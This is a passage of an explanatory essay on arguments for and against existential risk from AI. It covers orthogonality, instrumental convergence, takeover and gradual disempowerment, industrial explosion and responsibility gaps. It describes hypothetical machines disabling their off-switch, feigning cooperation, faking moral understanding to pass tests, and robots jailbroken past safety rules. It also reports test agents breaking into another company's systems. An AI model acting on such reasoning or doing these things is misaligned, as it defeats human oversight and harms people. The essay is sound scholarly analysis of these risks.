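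Bostrom allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent machine that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* suggests that "efficiency" would be a better word, because "intelligence" has too many other associations. With Bostrom's meaning, the orthogonality thesis is quite plausible, since these skills can serve harmful goals as well as good ones.

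The thesis concerns only what is possible, so it would be true even if every superintelligence that people ever built turned out to be kind. Bostrom makes the stronger claim that a machine with a simple goal would be easier to build than one with human-like values. This seems less obvious for today's systems, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing, although a system can learn what people value without valuing it.

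### Why a harmless goal might lead to harm

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. An agent with plans for the future will usually achieve more if it survives, keeps its present goals, thinks better, has better technology and controls more resources, even if it doesn't care about any of these for their own sake.

Suppose a machine's only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as it can over the next ten years. At the start of each year, there is a 10% chance that people switch it off for good, so on average it will work for about 5.9 years. If it disabled the switch, it would work for all ten. But if people would destroy it at once for trying and failing, the attempt is worthwhile only if it has at least a 59% chance of success. A weak machine would therefore leave the switch alone and seem safe, even though a stronger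 machine with the same goal would try to disable it.

Bostrom argues that a machine might cooperate as long as cooperation served its goal, then turn on people when it expected to do better without them. He concludes that good behavior in a weak system is poor evidence of how a strong one would behave.

Modest goals may not be safe either. A machine with the goal of making 32 paper clips could, after making them, keep gathering resources to check repeatedly that there were 32 and that each met the specification. Each check would be less useful than the one before, but the machine would continue unless checking had some downside or it had something better to do.

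Bostrom acknowledges that the thesis has limits. Gathering resources may use up more than it yields, especially for an agent without advanced technology or with equally powerful rivals. Nor does the usefulness of more power show that artificial agents would permanently disempower humanity, the outcome discussed in Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Almost every company would find more money useful, but few try to rob a bank. Thorstad has argued that the leading defenses of instrumental convergence do not establish the claim that the risk argument needs. The argument also needs the premises that a machine trying to disempower humanity would probably succeed, and that trade or cooperation would serve its goal less well.

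### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon think both premises of the standard argument are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. If they are right, the conclusion doesn't follow.

They argue that superintelligence in the singularity claim is *general* intelligence, meaning human intelligence but more of it. In the orthogonality thesis, intelligence is *instrumental*, meaning skill at reaching whatever goal the agent already has. The table shows what follows from using the same meaning in both.

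| Meaning of "intelligence" | Would the machine be beyond human control? | Could it have any goal? |
|---|---|---|
| General | Yes | Doubtful, since it could reflect on its goals and revise them |
| Instrumental | Doubtful, since it might never look beyond its task | Yes |

The case for the first row is that people can think about their goals and sometimes change them on moral grounds. Someone raised to care only about paper clips could come to see that this was a strange way to live. A machine that greatly exceeded human abilities should be able to do the same.

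Müller and Cannon point to programs that play Go, which are already superhuman at reaching a given goal but threaten nobody, because they process only information about the game. In the usual story, a more advanced game-playing machine realizes that it would win more often with more electricity and no people to interfere. But to realize this, it has to look beyond the game and consider what else matters. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may decide that a battle is not worth winning. A machine that could take over the world would have to be able to question its goals, as the general does.

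Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem by listing thoughts that a super-powerful Go machine might have. Defenders of the standard argument expect it to work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. They apparently don't expect it to conclude that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no good reason why the machine would reach the first two conclusions but not the last two.

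Müller and Cannon consider two ways to repair the argument. The first is to claim that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing for the machine to discover. But then people who warn about extinction could call it bad only by their own standards, and Müller and Cannon complain that nobody has stated or defended the claim. The second is to suppose that the machine would see what was right but not be moved to do it. They accept that this is possible but think it needs a substantial defense. They conclude that nobody has yet given a sound argument for existential risk from AI, though they admit they may have missed one. They also accept that a very capable instrumental system could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

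### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström answers that the standard argument needs only instrumental intelligence. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021), he agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal but doubts that reflection would often change the goal.

A machine whose only goal is to maximize the number of paper clips might consider switching to the goal of protecting ecosystems. Because it hasn't changed its goal yet, it would judge the switch by how many paper clips would result. Switching would almost certainly mean fewer, so it would keep its current goal.

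A machine that values paper clips might still adopt a new goal in some cases. A more powerful machine might threaten to destroy every paper clip it found unless the first machine switched goals, and promise 100 quadrillion paper clips if it did. The first machine would then switch for the sake of paper clips.

Häggström replies that the machine could consider every thought on the list, but that considering a claim is different from accepting it. A more intelligent agent is less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", it is also false that keeping a promise is better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of wins.

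This looks like a trick with the word "better", so Häggström tries definitions that don't depend on the machine's goal. Suppose "better" means a world with more pleasure and less suffering. The machine might then agree that killing everyone would make the world worse. But its likely response is "Yes, but so what", since it cares only about Go.

### A machine that passes an ethics exam

We can test this on a machine that has to be good at ethics. Suppose the Go machine's owners let it keep playing only if it passes a hard monthly oral exam in moral philosophy. The questions are always new, so it can't memorize the answers and has to work out what fairness requires in cases nobody has discussed before. It gets so good at this that philosophers ask it for advice.

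Nothing in this story gives the machine a reason to value fairness. It studies ethics because passing the exam lets it play more Go. A skilled con artist does something similar on a smaller scale, learning how honest people think in order to deceive them.

Someone could object that the machine only predicts what the examiners will accept, and that anyone who really understood that an act was wrong would feel some reluctance to do it. That may be true, but the machine would still be an expert at predicting and persuading people, and that expertise would make it dangerous even if it lacked real moral understanding. Bostrom similarly writes that an agent could be an excellent planner while lacking whatever faculty full moral understanding requires.

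Escaping the problem would require showing that no machine could become extremely capable without also becoming good. Häggström thinks this holds only if three disputed philosophical claims are all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent who knows them will act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is skeptical of it but can't rule it out. He also admits that his defense is partly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal, which would be false if the Tall Order were true.

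He concludes that the Tall Order reduces the risk without removing it. For example, a 10% risk of catastrophe falls to 8% if the Tall Order has a one-in-five chance of being true and, if true, would prevent it.

Even if the Tall Order is true, a superintelligence might still be dangerous. If the true morality were to maximize pleasure, it might convert all available matter, including people, into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram.

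*Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (Dung 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about orthogonality. Dung argues that a machine with no concern for others would usually have no reason to acquire one, even if it knew what morality required. Similarly, a footballer who wants his team to win has a reason not to start supporting the other side. Dung also considers contrary evidence. Very few of the great scientists of the 20th century supported the Nazis, which suggests that intelligence helps people see moral truths. But most people already care about others to some extent, so clearer thinking can help them act on that concern.

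In replies to readers online, Müller conceded that he and Cannon had no theory of goals, and that judging anything might require some goal to stay fixed. This brings him much closer to Häggström's position. He still maintained that the orthogonality thesis, as he and Cannon interpret it, would leave a machine unable even to consider whether a world with more pleasure is better than one with more pain. But Bostrom's version doesn't imply this, because an agent can consider a goal, and even discuss it expertly, without adopting it.

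The charge of equivocation therefore fails. We can drop the word "intelligence" and speak of a machine that is extremely good at reaching its goals in a wide range of situations. Such a machine could take into account how electricity, laws and people affect its plans, and it doesn't need to step outside the game in any other sense. The objection is still right that the standard argument assumes a machine with a definite final goal, by which it judges everything else.

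### Whether a machine would have to reason its way to a goal

The philosopher Steve Petersen challenges that assumption in *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016). He argues that even "maximize paper clips" is too vague for a machine to follow. The instruction leaves open whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometers long, or clips that can never hold paper because the machine has turned all the paper into clips. Programmers could not settle every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its final goal was.

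Petersen traces the puzzle of how anyone could learn a better final goal to David Hume. If an agent changes its final goal for a reason, the standard behind that reason seems to have been its real final goal already. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the agent hasn't learned anything. Yet people do seem to find better goals. When Dickens's Scrooge comes to value good company over money, we don't usually think that his goals changed at random.

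Petersen's answer is that an agent can look for coherence. It adjusts its goals and beliefs until they fit together, without treating any of them as untouchable. He then tries to get from coherence to ethics in several steps:

1. **Plans have to fit together over time.** Petersen borrows the example of Hortense, who doesn't care about pain on *future* Tuesdays. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on anesthetic. When Tuesday comes she will care very much and want to cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her there. She is more like two people at war than one person with a plan.
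2. **Software has no clear boundary between itself and others.** A program can copy or divide itself, so it has no sharp way to distinguish its own future self from a successor that shares its goals.
3. **The connection also runs backwards.** The machine is itself a successor of the people who designed it, so what they wanted helps to settle what its goal means. They presumably wanted paper clips that people could use.
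4. **The designers are connected to everyone else.** With no sharp line around anyone's goals, the machine ends up looking for coherence among the goals of all creatures, which Petersen thinks is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

The third step is the weakest. A woman whose parents raised her to run the family shop may understand exactly what they wanted and become a musician anyway. Wanting something different from what they wanted does not make her goals incoherent. Likewise, a machine could use its designers' intentions as evidence about what they meant by "paper clip" without sharing those intentions.

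Coherence is also not enough to make a goal good. Petersen accepts the philosopher Allan Gibbard's point that there could be a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants to maximize suffering. His argument therefore also depends on the machine believing that no sharp line separates it from people. But a machine could believe this and still care much more about what is close to it, as people do with their relatives.

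Petersen himself raises another objection, that programmers might be able to specify a paper clip exactly, down to its alloy, shape and size. A superintelligence with that goal would have nothing to learn, and he concedes that "we would still be in serious trouble". Machines can also acquire goals without reasoning about them. In the experiment with keys and chests described earlier, an AI learned to collect keys because that had worked in training, without working out what its trainers intended.

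Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. He thinks that is enough to affect how much people should spend on AI safety, but he still recommends great caution.

### Whether the danger needs an explosion

In his later work, Bostrom uses the speed of an intelligence explosion to explain how one machine could come to dominate the world. Thorstad attributes this reasoning to both Bostrom and Yudkowsky: very fast growth would give a single project a decisive lead before anyone else could catch up, and its superintelligence could then impose its will on everyone. Without fast growth, this explanation largely fails, even if orthogonality and instrumental convergence are true.

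Other arguments don't rely on an explosion. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, separate the problem of power-seeking from the claim that human-level AI would lead to rapid further progress. A machine that gained its abilities slowly could still seek power. Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives a six-step argument for an existential catastrophe by 2070. Thorstad notes that Carlsmith replaces Bostrom's "cognitive superpowers" with more ordinary ones, such as hacking, money, social influence and access to weapons.

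Dung has also defended an argument of this kind, which runs roughly as follows:

1. By 2100 people will be able to build AI that could permanently disempower humanity.
2. If they can build it, competition and failures of coordination mean that they will.
3. Some of this AI will be misaligned, meaning that its goals are not the ones its designers intended.
4. Disempowering people would serve most such goals, so this AI will try to do it.
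5. It will succeed.

Dung thinks AI could be capable enough to be dangerous without being superintelligent, if it surpassed people in areas that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. Running many copies could partly make up for the lack of superintelligence. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever had trained one could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, which would not get tired and could coordinate almost instantly.

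The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the conclusion. But the uncertainty adds up. If each premise has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, all five are true with a probability of about 59%. At 70% each, the figure is about 17%. (The conclusion could still be true for some other reason, so these are minimum figures.)

The argument depends largely on its first premise. The last premise is true almost by definition, because Dung counts an AI as capable of disempowering humanity only if it *would* succeed if it tried. He supports the first premise partly by comparing AI with humans, who came to dominate other mammals through superior intelligence. But humans design and test AI systems and control their electricity supply, and other mammals had no comparable control over humans. The comparison shows that intelligence can bring power, but it doesn't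 show how large an advantage a machine would need over opponents who anticipate the threat.

Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that AI might seize vast power without leaving people powerless, so an argument for human disempowerment must also show that people would lose their power. A machine might, for example, control an enormous amount of computing power while people went on governing themselves.

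Thorstad's point that slower growth leaves rivals and governments time to respond applies to all of these arguments. He also objects that Carlsmith gives little argument that hacking, money and the rest would be enough to disempower humanity permanently by 2070. Dung's point about copies partly answers this objection, because many machines working together could be powerful even if none was extraordinary. But the answer holds only if the copies would work together against people, and copies that different companies and governments were using for different purposes might interfere with each other.

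Some writers expect people to lose control without any machine trying to take it. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, an online commentary, quotes a paper arguing that even small, steady improvements in AI could have this result. Machines would outcompete people in almost every role, including work, decision-making, art and companionship. Firms and governments that relied on people would lose out to those that didn't. The paper warns that making each system do what its designers want would not be enough to prevent this.

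This argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion or the orthogonality thesis, and it makes the extra time from slow growth less reassuring. Governments would probably react to an attack by a machine, but it isn't clear what would make them react to thousands of separate decisions to replace a person with something cheaper. However, a slow process also gives people many chances to change course while they still have votes, property and control over the law. To show that this process is an existential risk, the argument's defenders have to explain why people would miss all of those chances and why the loss would be permanent.

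## Whether AI needs robots to be dangerous

People who argue that AI could take over mostly imagine it using hacking, money and persuasion, not robots. Some of them think robots are unnecessary, because an AI could do enormous harm without a body. Others think robots matter a great deal, because an AI that needs people to run the power stations has a reason to keep them alive, and capable robots would remove that reason. These views are compatible, and robots can also injure people, spy on them and take their jobs, whether or not anyone ever builds a superintelligence.

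### Harm without a body

Someone who can't leave a hospital bed but has a laptop and a bank account can still hire staff, buy land and pay a builder to put up a house. An AI with the same access could do much the same, provided that other people, or their computers, accepted its instructions. (Whether a machine could become intelligent without a body is a separate question.)

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) traces the danger from an autonomous system to a combination of conditions, including its abilities, its freedom to act unsupervised, its access to the outside world and its capacity to keep operating. A robot body provides one kind of access, but so do a network connection and a payment account. An AI that controls a large company's money would presumably be more dangerous than the same AI controlling a robot vacuum cleaner.

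OpenAI and METR both reported that in July 2026, agents OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The agents did real harm without robots, but the break-in doesn't show that software could kill large numbers of people, or hold on to power once people tried to stop it. Sienicki and Sienicki insist on separate evidence for each step towards a catastrophe, namely that the damage would spread, that attempts to stop it would fail, and that people would be unable to recover afterwards.

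Human extinction would be especially hard to cause, because people live in so many places and circumstances that some might adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. Permanent disempowerment might not involve a disaster, since people could lose control gradually. An AI could hold power entirely through people who carried out its instructions, as human rulers do.

But everyone who acts for a machine can also refuse, or go to the police. A robot under the machine's control would do neither.

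### Dependence on people

Computers need electricity, spare parts and eventually new chips, and people supply all of them. A machine that killed everyone would therefore soon stop working, so one with long-term plans would have a reason not to do it.

The machine from the previous section, whose goal is to calculate digits of pi for the next ten years, would run for only about 5.9 of those years on average, because people may switch it off. If it killed everyone and the electricity failed a year later, it would run for only one year, so leaving people alone would serve its goal better. If robots were certain to keep the power stations going, it would run for all ten years, and killing everyone would serve its goal better. If the robots might fail, the attack would be worthwhile only if they had at least a 54% chance of keeping the power on.

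A machine's need for people is a real but limited safeguard. It wouldn't stop a machine whose goal was to win a game that ends on Friday, because a power cut on Saturday wouldn't affect that goal. It also wouldn't stop a machine that underestimated how much it needed people, or a person who used an AI to cause as much destruction as possible.

An AI's dependence on human workers gives some protection against extinction but much less against disempowerment. Without robots, the AI would need engineers, miners, chip makers and the farmers who feed them to stay alive and keep working, but it wouldn't need them to hold political power.

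An AI without robots might be able to pay, persuade or force people to do the physical work. Payment looks easiest, since plenty of people already work for employers they have never met. Force is harder, because forced workers can sabotage what they build and need guards, who can change sides if they are human. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) warn in *Embodied AI* that robots could provide both the surveillance and the threat of violence behind an AI-assisted dictatorship, which would make human guards unnecessary. An AI could therefore rule people through persuasion and coercion instead of robots, though less securely, but it would need robots for physical work in a world without people.

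An AI could gain power before the robots existed, because it could get people to build them. It would need the robots only to do without people. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organization Coefficient Giving, estimates how long this might take if an AI able to do all human cognitive work arrived today. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, while electricity generation would take about four years to double. During those years people could still refuse to work.

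But an AI might only have to wait, because people have their own reasons to build robots. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock, in place of people paid $30 an hour, would pay for itself in six weeks. This assumes that the robot works as fast as a person and that the price of labor stays the same as robots multiply, though it probably wouldn't. Even if the robot took two years to pay for itself, companies would be eager to buy it. The safeguard could then disappear through ordinary business, without the AI doing anything suspicious.

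For now the safeguard seems intact. About 7,000 humanoid robots were sold for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to figures from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, reported in The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Many went to research institutions or to companies that wanted them for collecting data, and carmakers were trying out at most a few dozen each. The federation's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) adds that most uses of humanoids are still specialized and often need a person to operate the robot remotely.

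People's dependence on one another also protects them from each other. Governments have long needed citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and Binder argues that this need has helped to keep governments accountable. Rulers with enough oil money can already ignore their people, and he fears that full automation could let every government do the same. Governments in that position may be tempted to ignore their people, but they won't necessarily do so. Norway, for example, was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is one.

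### Dangers that don't require superintelligence

Embodied AI perceives and acts through a physical machine. Perlo and colleagues divide its risks into physical, informational, economic and social ones. They mostly set aside military uses, and they admit that "embodied AI" is partly a marketing term used to distinguish recent products from older robots. None of these risks requires a machine to be more intelligent than people, and some arise because a machine isn't intelligent enough.

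Robot accidents are an old problem in factories, but engineers there can keep people away from a moving arm. A robot that works among people has to understand what it is doing, or it might put a full glass of milk on a tilted table. It might also misjudge a real room because the simulation it trained in was different. Perlo and colleagues cite several reports of rising injuries after workplaces introduced AI-controlled robots. Busier workplaces also have more injuries, so a rise in the total doesn't by itself show that the robots are more dangerous than what they replaced.

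Researchers have also shown that people can manipulate a robot's instructions so that it ignores the safety rules of the language model controlling it. With a chatbot, the result is harmful text, but with a robot it can be a harmful movement. Filtering out dangerous language isn't enough to prevent this. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a harmlessly worded instruction can still lead to a dangerous action in the wrong surroundings. It recommends checking each planned action against physical limits and adding hardware that blocks unsafe commands. A device that limits the force of a robot's arm works the same way whether a dangerous command comes from an attacker, a software fault or a misunderstanding.

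Robots that share software can all fail at once. A faulty update could reach every automated forklift of the same model on the same night, whereas a careless forklift driver endangers only one warehouse. So a low accident rate in normal times may be a poor guide to the worst case.

Robots make surveillance worse because they can move. A security camera covers one place, but a household robot may carry cameras, microphones and touch sensors from room to room. Someone with access to its data could follow a family's life at all hours. European privacy law requires whoever collects personal data to document what they collect and how they use it. Perlo and colleagues doubt that this requirement works well for a robot in a public place, where passers-by may not know who is recording them or how to refuse.

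The economic risks, by contrast, arise when robots work *too* well. In the past, people whose work was automated could often move to jobs that machines did badly. An AI that could do everything might leave no such physical jobs. Those who could afford robots would gain most, while others might have to rent them. Employers who no longer needed workers would also have less reason to listen to them. Perlo and colleagues reviewed policy in the United States, the European Union and Britain and found very little that addresses these risks.

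The rules on physical safety are stronger, but many are written for machines with a fixed job. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires a machine to stay within its defined task and area of movement. This suits an industrial arm better than a household robot, whose appeal is that its owner can think of new tasks for it. Perlo and colleagues also complain that EU laws contradict each other on accident records, since the Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to keep safety data for a year and the AI Act requires at least six months. This seems less serious, because a company that keeps its records for a year satisfies both.

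They recommend mandatory safety tests and certificates before such robots go into public use. This seems sensible, but regulators should compare a robot with what it replaces. A driverless car that crashed half as often as human drivers would still injure people, but banning it would lead to more injuries. These dangers are much better established than the danger of an AI takeover. Most are also easier to correct, because an injury or a privacy scandal gives people a reason to change the rules.

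### Robots that build robots

Perlo and colleagues also ask whether governments should let embodied AI systems build other such systems, a question they think policymakers have neglected. The idea goes back to von Neumann's self-reproducing machine, described earlier, which he assumed could pick up ready-made parts from its surroundings. But real robots need motors, batteries and chips. Making these takes factories, mines and power stations, so robots that reproduced themselves would also have to reproduce most of an industrial economy.

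In 2025 Davidson and Hadshar, of the research organization Forethought, called this kind of rapid growth an "industrial explosion". Unlike an intelligence explosion, it could happen without new inventions, because it only requires machines that make more machines. The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would dramatically raise economic growth, but automating research alone might not.

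A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, since 2 to the tenth power is 1,024. That takes ten years at one doubling a year, or ten months at one a month.

Binder estimates the doubling time using another of von Neumann's ideas, a way to calculate how fast an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it produces. He applies it to US government tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He finds that physical output could double about once a year if machines did all the work using the methods of 2017.

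This is so much faster than present growth mainly because people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Suppose that $100 worth of factories, machines and power stations can produce $60 worth of goods a year, and that $10 worth of equipment wears out. If people consume four-fifths of the output, $12 is left for new equipment. After replacing what wore out, the economy has grown by 2%. If it reinvested all $60, it would grow by 50% and double in about 21 months. Today this would be pointless because nobody would be available to work in the new factories, but once robots can do the work, the economy can build more of them to staff the factories.

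The table shows how long a thousandfold increase would take at various growth rates. The first row uses the actual growth rate of industrial robots, and the next four use Binder's estimates for a fully automated economy.

| Case | Doubling time | Time for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots, 2018 to 2025 | just under 7 years | almost 70 years |
| Automated economy without fossil fuels | nearly 2 years | nearly 20 years |
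| Automated economy that reinvests half its output | 20 months | about 17 years |
| Automated economy that reinvests everything | about 1 year | about 10 years |
| The same, once production methods adapt to robots | 4 to 8 months | 3 to 7 years |
| One doubling a month | 1 month | 10 months |

*The AI industrial explosion part 3*, from Binder's more technical series, gives the estimate of four to eight months. The estimate allows for changes such as cheaper, shorter-lived equipment, and Binder describes it as a collection of separate effects, each uncertain.

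### What limits the doubling time

Construction time limits how fast an automated economy could grow. According to *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Binder finds that an automated economy could still double in well under two years with such delays included. Doubling every month would need a radically different kind of production, because if a factory took six months to build, the economy would have to grow to 64 times its size before the factory opened. Physics doesn't rule this out, since some bacteria can copy themselves in under half an hour, but nobody knows how to run heavy industry like that.

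Energy is a more serious limit than metals. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so the economy could pay much more for ore without slowing much. Oil is scarcer. Binder calculates that building the equipment for an economy four times today's size would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. Solar panels, batteries and nuclear power could replace fossil fuels, though growth would be slower.

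Chips might be a bottleneck too. One reader of *The AI industrial explosion part 1* argued that even huge spending might not quickly expand chipmaking, which is complicated and can involve long waits for equipment. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, so the industry could start expanding early to offset long delays. But he admitted that his data might obscure the problem by including chips in a larger sector. The reader's objection stands until someone separates out the chip data, because a small industry can hold up a large one if nothing can replace its product.

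Binder's estimates also depend heavily on machines being able to do every necessary task. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 could do the remaining one. That is right if people can retrain, but 20-fold growth is only a little over four doublings. For production to grow a thousandfold with the same workforce, people could be needed for at most a thousandth of the work. Binder expects machines to have learned the last tasks by then, which is plausible but has to be argued separately for each task.

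People could also choose to stop the growth. Binder thinks this would be very hard, since a country that banned the robots would fall behind one that didn't. If output doubled every year, a two-year head start would mean four times the production, including of weapons. This gives governments a strong incentive to allow the robots, but they might still agree to limits if they feared each other's robots enough.

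All these calculations concern how fast an industrial explosion *could* go. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows that such an explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. The comment is fair, because Binder starts from an AI that can do all human cognitive work, and we can't infer from his figures when, or whether, anyone will build one.

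The number of robots is growing much more slowly than this today. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026, factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, or about one for every 1,600 people. That was 9% more than the year before. A thousandfold increase would bring the number to 5 billion, more than one for every two people alive. The federation expects factories to install 655,000 new robots in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, an increase in yearly installations of only about 7% a year. The forecast doesn't contradict Binder, because it isn't for a world in which AI can do all human work.

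The number of humanoid robots may grow much faster. The Straits Times also reported that Bank of America expects manufacturers to ship 90,000 of them in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030. If both are yearly figures, shipments would double about every 13 months. But sales of new products often grow quickly from a small start, and people would still do much of the work of making these robots.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* suggests a way to measure how close robots are to making one another, which counting them can't show. The measure is the share of each dollar spent on a product that ultimately goes to the owners of machines and other capital, rather than to workers, across the whole supply chain. If robots did all the work of making robots, from the mine to the assembly line, the owners' share would approach 100%. The share could also rise because wages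 fell or profits grew, so a small increase would mean little. A large and lasting increase in the owners' share for robots, chips and electricity would suggest that their production was coming to depend less on people.

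## Who is responsible for harm done by autonomous robots

When an ordinary machine injures someone, a person or company is usually to blame. The manufacturer may have built it badly, the owner may have neglected it, or the operator may have been careless. But a robot that learns can injure someone by doing something nobody designed, ordered or expected. Some philosophers think this creates a responsibility gap, where a machine causes harm and it would be unfair to hold any person responsible.

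Being responsible for harm can mean deserving blame or punishment, owing compensation, or owing the victim an explanation. An insurer, for example, pays for a car crash without being to blame for it. So even if no one is responsible for a robot's harm in one of these senses, someone could be responsible in another.

### Matthias's argument

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). His argument runs roughly like this:

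1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and foresee what it will do.
2. A learning machine changes its behavior after it leaves the factory, in response to experiences that its maker never sees.
3. So its maker can't fully control or foresee what it will do.
4. Its user can't either, because the user didn't program it and can't tell what it has learned.
5. So if something the machine has learned leads to harm, neither the maker nor the user is responsible.

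The machine is not a good candidate for blame either. According to Müller's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a being is usually thought to need knowledge, control, the ability to act on reasons and the capacity to suffer or feel joy before it can be blamed. Today's robots probably lack at least the last. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up learning machines, so he concluded that society would have to face the responsibility gap.

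Suppose a hospital has a robot that lifts patients out of bed. The manufacturer tested its original technique, but the robot also learns on the ward, and after a few months it starts to take more of each patient's weight under the arms. This is quicker and works well for most people, but it breaks the shoulder of a woman with brittle bones. The programmers never wrote the new technique, and the nurse only told the robot to lift the patient, an instruction she had given hundreds of times without anyone being hurt. If Matthias is right, nobody is responsible for the injury.

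The argument is weakest in its assumption about what people need to foresee. Nobody could have known that the robot would break this woman's shoulder, but the manufacturer knew that it would try new techniques on frail people, and it is easy to foresee that some of those techniques will be dangerous. If one lift in 10,000 causes a serious injury and the hospital does 50 lifts a day, it should expect about two serious injuries a year, even though it can't tell who will be injured.

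The manufacturer could have limited the robot's force, tested each new technique in a simulation or stopped the robot from learning on the ward. A manufacturer that took none of these precautions was negligent in the ordinary sense. No one is to blame only if everyone took reasonable care and the robot still hurt someone. The same can happen with a well-tested drug when a patient has an unpredictable reaction.

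### Sparrow's argument about weapons

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. If a human pilot did this, it would be a war crime. Sparrow considers whom we could hold responsible and rules out each candidate.

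He rules out the programmers because they may have warned the army that the weapon could choose the wrong target. He also argues that the more autonomous a system is, the less its choices can be attributed to its programmers. He compares programmers to parents, who are not responsible for what their children do as adults.

The commander ordered the mission but not the attack on the surrendering soldiers. Sparrow thinks that if the weapon really chooses its own targets, it is unfair to blame the commander for a choice the order didn't determine.

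He rules out holding the machine responsible because we can't punish it. We could switch it off or take it apart, but he thinks punishment requires something that can suffer.

Sparrow then adds a principle from the ethics of war, that a war can be just only if someone can be justly held responsible for the deaths in it. He thinks we owe even our enemies this much respect. He concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical, because nobody would be responsible for the deaths they caused. He notes that child soldiers raise a similar problem, because they are too independent for their commander to control fully but too young to bear full responsibility.

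The argument is least convincing about the commander. If the weapon is predictable, the commander can foresee what it will do and is responsible for sending it. If it is unpredictable, sending it near people who might surrender is reckless and seriously wrong, like firing a gun through a closed door without knowing who is behind it.

Sparrow could answer that recklessness is a lesser wrong than deliberately killing people who have surrendered. This is true, and the difference may matter to the victims' families. But someone is still responsible for the recklessness, so the gap in responsibility is much smaller than if nobody were to blame.

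### Accepting responsibility in advance

*Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, 2015) suggests a simple way to close the responsibility gap. Before an army uses an autonomous weapon, a sufficiently senior person could freely agree to take responsibility for whatever the weapon does. If nobody is willing to, the army shouldn't use it.

Assigning responsibility by agreement would work well for compensation and explanations, because people can take on those duties voluntarily. It is less convincing for blame. If a man offers to serve his brother's prison sentence, the offer doesn't make him guilty of the crime. Likewise, a general who took every precaution doesn't deserve punishment as a war criminal just because she signed a form accepting responsibility.

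But the agreement might still prevent harm. A general who knows she will answer for the weapon has a strong reason to find out how it behaves, and to refuse to use it if nobody can tell her. If she signs without finding out, she is to blame for that.

### Meaningful human control

Many campaigners and governments say that people must keep "meaningful human control" over weapons. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, told UN delegates in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful responsibility is possible only with such control. The phrase is vague, but the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a definite sense in 2018. They set two conditions:

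- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the morally relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person who understands what it can do and understands that they are morally responsible for it.

The aircraft in Sparrow's example fails the tracking condition because it attacked even though the soldiers' surrender was a decisive reason not to. The hospital robot also fails the tracking condition if it adjusts its technique for speed without considering how fragile a patient is. It fails the tracing condition if nobody at the hospital or the manufacturer understood that it was still learning.

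Neither condition requires a person to approve every action. A system that shoots down incoming missiles might meet both without anyone pressing a button, if its designers and operators understand it well and it is used only where there is nothing else to hit. A person can also approve every action without having meaningful control. An officer who has to approve 100 targets an hour has 36 seconds for each, which may be too little time to notice a mistake.

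Engineers and commanders can use these conditions to avoid a gap. The conditions don't directly settle who is to blame when a system fails to meet them, but the obvious candidates are the people who put it into use anyway.

### Whether there is a gap at all

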